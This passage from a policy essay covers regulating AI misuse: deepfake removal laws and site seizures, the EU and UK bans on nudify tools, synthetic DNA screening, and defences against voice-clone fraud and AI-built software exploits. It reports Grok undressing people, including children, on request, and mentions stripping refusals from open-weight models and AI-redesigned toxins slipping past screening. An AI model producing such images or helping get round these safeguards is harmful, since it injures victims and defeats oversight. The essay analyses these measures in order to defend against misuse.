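The researchers conclude that activity moved to other sites and that deepfake posting did not fall overall. The evidence that posting did not fall is stronger than the evidence that activity moved. Activity on site A began to rise in mid-March, before the House vote, perhaps because a British deadline for websites fell that month. The 4chan ranking had only ten sections, so a section could come first by chance one time in ten. AI image tools were also improving over the same period, which would raise deepfake posting but not posting in the comparison sections.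 Some of the growth might therefore have happened without the law or the closure.

Still, nothing in the figures suggests that the new law deterred people. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on the 4chan board, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as wives, classmates and co-workers. The study ended before the first conviction and before platforms had to remove anything, so it measures only the effect of announcing the law.

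### Removing the material and closing the sites

The Take It Down Act also requires covered platforms to give people a way to request the removal of such images, and to take down the image and any identical copies they know of within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing these requirements on 19 May. Victims whose requests get no result can report the platform on a government website, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains.

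Removal can help a victim even if copies survive, because it matters a great deal whether colleagues and relatives come across the picture on a large social network or would have to search for it on an obscure forum. Two days is a long time, though, since most of the people a victim knows may have seen the picture by then. The duty also doesn't cover a newly generated picture of the same person, so the victim has to make another request, and nobody can delete files that people have saved.

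Anonymous and foreign offenders are harder to deal with, but authorities can seize a site's domain name, the address that visitors type in, without first finding the person behind it. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 sites with sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people. He said that his office could act as long as a site was accessible from Manhattan. In June the federal government had seized two domains with thousands of forged images. A seizure cuts the operator off from visitors who knew the old address, but the operator may still have the files and can open another site.

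Private companies can have the same effect without a court. MrDeepfakes closed because a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently and the site had lost data, according to a notice quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). But according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, MrDeepfakes had opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. Site A's deepfake section has also had more than six times as many contributors as MrDeepfakes did.

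Sites that host models have also come under pressure. Civitai, where Hawkins and colleagues counted more than 34,000 celebrity variants, lost its card payment processor in May 2025 and banned models of real people the same month. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite its switch to cryptocurrency as an example of how sites adapt when payment companies leave. In July 2025 the reporter Emanuel Maiberg found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the variants to Hugging Face. Both cases suggest that removal works best on casual users, who take whatever is easiest to find, and does little to stop a committed group that keeps archives.

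### Banning tools made for abuse

The Take It Down Act doesn't ban "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. When the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer these tools, it relied on the Act's removal duty, because the companies appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. The companies risk penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but a company could presumably set up a request form and keep offering its tool.

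The European Union has now banned the tools themselves. An amendment to the AI Act prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A second prohibition covers child sexual abuse material. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the final text, under which a supplier breaks the law in either of two cases:

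- The system is intended to produce such material.
- Producing it is a foreseeable and repeatable outcome that takes no "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second case matters most for general image generators, because their developers can't escape the prohibition by saying they never intended the model for abuse. The prohibitions have applied to both existing and new systems since 2 December 2026. A guide to the amendments, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the maximum penalty as €35 million or 7% of turnover. It is too early for evidence of the prohibitions' effects.

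How the ban applies to open-weight models is uncertain. A developer might train an image generator to refuse requests for nudes and publish the weights, and a user might then remove the refusals or add a LoRA variant in 15 minutes. Regulators will have to decide whether the user's change is a significant technical modification. If it is, responsibility probably falls on the user rather than the developer. Otherwise, hardly any capable open-weight image generator has adequate safeguards. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists removing harmful pictures from the training data as a possible safeguard, the approach Evo 2's developers took with viruses. It also says that what a developer must do about reported misuse depends on how it released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example.

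Britain goes further on child abuse imagery by making possession of the tool a crime. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. Section 99 covers tools for making fake intimate images, but Mondaq lists only making, adapting, supplying and offering to supply as offences, not possession. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* include "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to cover a model's weights or a small LoRA file.

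A possession offence covers copies that a removal duty can't, because the file is illegal on every disk that holds it. Police still have to find those copies, usually while investigating something else.

Anyone relying on these sections should check that they are in force. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) says the Act takes effect on 29 June. But SHLA's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), from an association of housing lawyers, said on 3 July that practitioners would have to wait to use the Act's tools. British acts often come into force in stages, so both may be right about different parts.

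### The burden on lawful users

The best-developed objection to tool bans is that they also cover legitimate products. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology in 2026, and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block it under the First Amendment's free speech clause. Mike Masnick, a long-standing critic of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, sides with the company in Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026). He thinks people should shun nudification apps and their users, but that Minnesota's law is so broad that it is almost certainly unconstitutional.

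The European text avoids much of this objection. It leaves developers free to build the technical capability. It excludes cartoons, people who can't be identified, medical imaging and programs for trying on clothes, provided that they expose no intimate parts or have the person's consent. Users break the law only if they use a system to make the forbidden material, so a photographer who retouches holiday pictures with a badly protected program isn't breaking it. An American court might still object to the duty to install safeguards, because US law protects speech more strongly than European law does. Narrow drafting also slows enforcement, because proving what a tool was for, or that its safeguards were inadequate, takes longer than showing that it can produce nudes.

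### Rules for services that run models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. Around the turn of 2026, Grok edited photographs to undress people, including children, when users asked it to, and posted the results publicly. Techdirt reports that police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse material, in some cases because the social network X, which hosts Grok, had reported them to the American clearing house for such material. A service can detect a lot of abuse, but this helps little if its owner doesn't first prevent the model from complying.

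Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of models and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. They work against ordinary users of a cooperative service. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Anyone who can fine-tune the weights can remove the controls inside the model, though controls outside it, such as a hosting company's identity checks, may remain. Checking every request also intrudes on the privacy of many people who have done nothing wrong.

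The EU's AI Act also requires providers, under Article 50(2), to add machine-readable marks to synthetic audio, images, video and text. Lewis Silkin (2026) gives the start date as 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December for those already on the market. A phone or social network could use the marks to warn people, but people who run a model at home can leave them out. A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that content is real, and the public may come to trust unmarked fakes more than before.

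### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Punishment afterwards is inadequate for a harm as large as a pandemic, so rules for biology have to apply earlier. People usually need DNA made by someone else to turn a computer design into an organism. Companies that synthesise DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks apply to every order, whichever model produced the design, and most customers never notice them.

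Screening of synthetic DNA orders has been largely voluntary. Many leading suppliers follow an industry consortium's screening protocol. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. The rule didn't cover privately funded buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one.

Tests have found serious gaps in the screening of DNA orders. In 2024 Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in an FBI-approved exercise. In 2025 a Microsoft team showed in the journal *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. The team worked with the software's developers on a repair before publishing, and afterwards about 3% of the designs most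 likely to work still got through. The repair is fairly encouraging, since changes to a few programs improved the checks of many suppliers at once. But the influenza exercise shows that good software is of little use when a supplier doesn't apply it properly. A legal duty to screen orders, enforced with regular test orders, would address that weakness, though customers could turn to suppliers in other countries or make DNA with machines in their own laboratories.

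### Giving defenders access first

Project Glasswing gave some defenders a head start on software flaws in 2026, but no law required it. Anthropic decided who could join, so a volunteer project that thousands of companies depend on might be left out because nobody thought of it.

Such programmes are also fragile. The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 offline also cut off the security partners using Mythos 5, and the first partners to regain access waited two weeks. A government that wants defenders to have a head start could exempt them from such orders in advance and pay for small projects' access. It would have to accept some risk of theft or misuse, which grows with every organisation admitted.

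Lawmakers have done more about what happens after someone finds a flaw. From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. The Act's main duties, including providing security updates throughout a product's support period, start in December 2027.

### The case for resilience and its limits

Some researchers would put measures like these at the centre of AI policy. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling which models exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and blocks good uses along with bad ones. They urge governments to reduce the harm that a capability does once it has spread. Their framework includes measures to avoid a harmful use, for example by making it illegal or less profitable, to defend against it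 when it happens, and to remedy the damage. Lennart Heim, who defends compute thresholds as a first filter, co-authored the paper, so the two approaches don't exclude each other.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a similar view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but expect people and organisations to determine how fast its effects arrive. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

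The main reply is that some capabilities favour the attacker however well society prepares. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) recalls a thought experiment from philosophy in which nuclear weapons are easy to make, and preventing their use would require measures that few free societies would tolerate. He expected small and open models to spread, and advised developers to consider whether their work might create such a "vulnerable world".

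Resilience is a sufficient policy when losses are limited, separate and repairable, as they usually are with fraud. Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts to defraud families and a defence stops 99% of them. If each of the ten successes costs a family $5,000, the defence has cut the loss from $5 million to $50,000, which a bank can repay. If each success instead started a pandemic, even one would be a catastrophe. When a single success could kill millions, resilience still helps, through vaccines or cleaner indoor air, but there is a much stronger case for also keeping the capability rare.

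Software lies between these extremes. Repairs to it last, but an attacker who breaks into the computer systems of a hospital or a power company may do irreversible damage.

### A package for voice fraud

A criminal can clone the voice of someone's daughter or company director and ask for an urgent money transfer. Speech models are cheap to train and already public, so rules against this fraud have to work without restricting the models themselves.

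The target of a scam call can do the most for the least money by hanging up and calling back on a known number. If a company makes 50 payments a year to new or changed accounts and spends ten minutes checking each by phone, the checks take about eight hours of staff time. Families can do the same for free, though a frightened grandparent may forget to.

Banks are the next defence, because almost every such fraud needs a payment. British rules show how to give them a reason to act. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into making a domestic transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. Banks may also delay a payment they have good reason to suspect.

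Delays inconvenience honest customers. In a hypothetical case, a bank handles 10 million transfers a year and holds one in a thousand for a phone call, or 10,000 in total. If one held transfer in 20 is fraudulent, the bank stops 500 frauds and delays 9,500 honest payments. If each fraud would have caused an average loss of $5,000 and each call costs $10, the bank spends $100,000 to prevent $2.5 million in losses.

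| Who acts | At which point | Measure | Cost | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families and companies | The target | Call back on a known number; require a second person to approve large payments | Minutes per payment | People who panic or forget |
| Banks | The payment | Hold suspicious transfers; reimburse victims | About $10 per call in the example, plus reimbursements | Cash, gift cards, cryptocurrency and most foreign transfers |
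| Phone companies | The call | Verify caller IDs; cut off companies that carry illegal calls | Equipment and staff | Calls through messaging apps |
| Voice-cloning services | The service | Check that the speaker has agreed; mark the audio; keep records | Some delay for honest customers | Models that criminals run themselves |
| Police and regulators | The act | Prosecute fraud and impersonation | Long investigations | Offenders in countries that don't cooperate |

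The table lists the measures in a sensible order of priority. Calling back and holding payments work just as well against a human impersonator, so the money spent on them isn't wasted if cloned voices cause only a small share of fraud, as the FBI's confirmed figures suggest. Rules for voice-cloning services are worth having because careless criminals will use the easiest product. These rules come late in the list because criminals can readily use open-weight speech models instead.

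American law protects scam victims least when it comes to payments, because those who transfer the money themselves often have no right to get it back. In September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to change its rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies, or take other action, because advertising systems on online platforms may spread such scams. That wouldn't help people deceived by an AI imitation of a relative.

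### A package for software exploitation

By autumn 2026 a downloadable model could turn a published security fix into a working attack on Firefox in less than two days. For any one user, the danger from a fix that attackers can see lasts for

days exposed = days until the user installs the fix − days an attacker needs to build the attack

If the project publishes the changed code a week before the update arrives, and the attack takes two days to prepare, every user is exposed for five days. A hospital scanner that gets one update a year may be exposed for almost the whole year. No rule about models can slow the attacker once the weights are public, so the package has to shorten the time between publishing the code and delivering the update.

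Software projects can do this by releasing the update at the same time as the code that reveals the flaw. This costs little money, but it goes against the habits of open-source developers, who normally work in public. A project can also attack its own releases before anyone else does. Epoch AI's team spent about $1,000 per version on Firefox. At that rate, testing a weekly release would cost about $52,000 a year, plus preparation, which was the larger part of the team's bill. Mozilla can afford that, but a volunteer who maintains a small component can't, so the companies and governments that depend on the component would have to pay.

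| Who acts | At which point | Measure | Cost | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of closed models | Access to the model | Let software projects use new models before the public does | Delayed sales; risk of theft | Projects nobody invites; flaws nobody finds |
| Software projects | The target | Attack their own releases; publish the fix and the update together | About $52,000 a year for weekly tests, plus preparation | Abandoned software |
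| Organisations that run the software | The target | Install updates automatically; isolate machines that can't be updated; keep offline backups | Staff time and occasional failures after an update | Equipment that must stay connected |
| Companies that host open-weight models | The service | Check customers and block those who attack others | Less privacy for honest customers | Attackers with their own servers |
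| Governments | The act and the target | Prosecute attackers; fund small projects; require reports and updates | Public money | State-backed attackers |

Installing updates quickly is also risky, because a faulty update can stop a business just as an intruder can. An organisation can reduce that risk by updating a few machines first and the rest a day later, though this leaves the remaining machines exposed for an extra day.

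Early access belongs in the package only while a closed model is clearly ahead. But each new version of the software can introduce flaws, so projects need money for testing every year, not just during the head start. Old industrial equipment remains the largest gap because its owners often can't install a fix even when one exists, and replacing it takes years.
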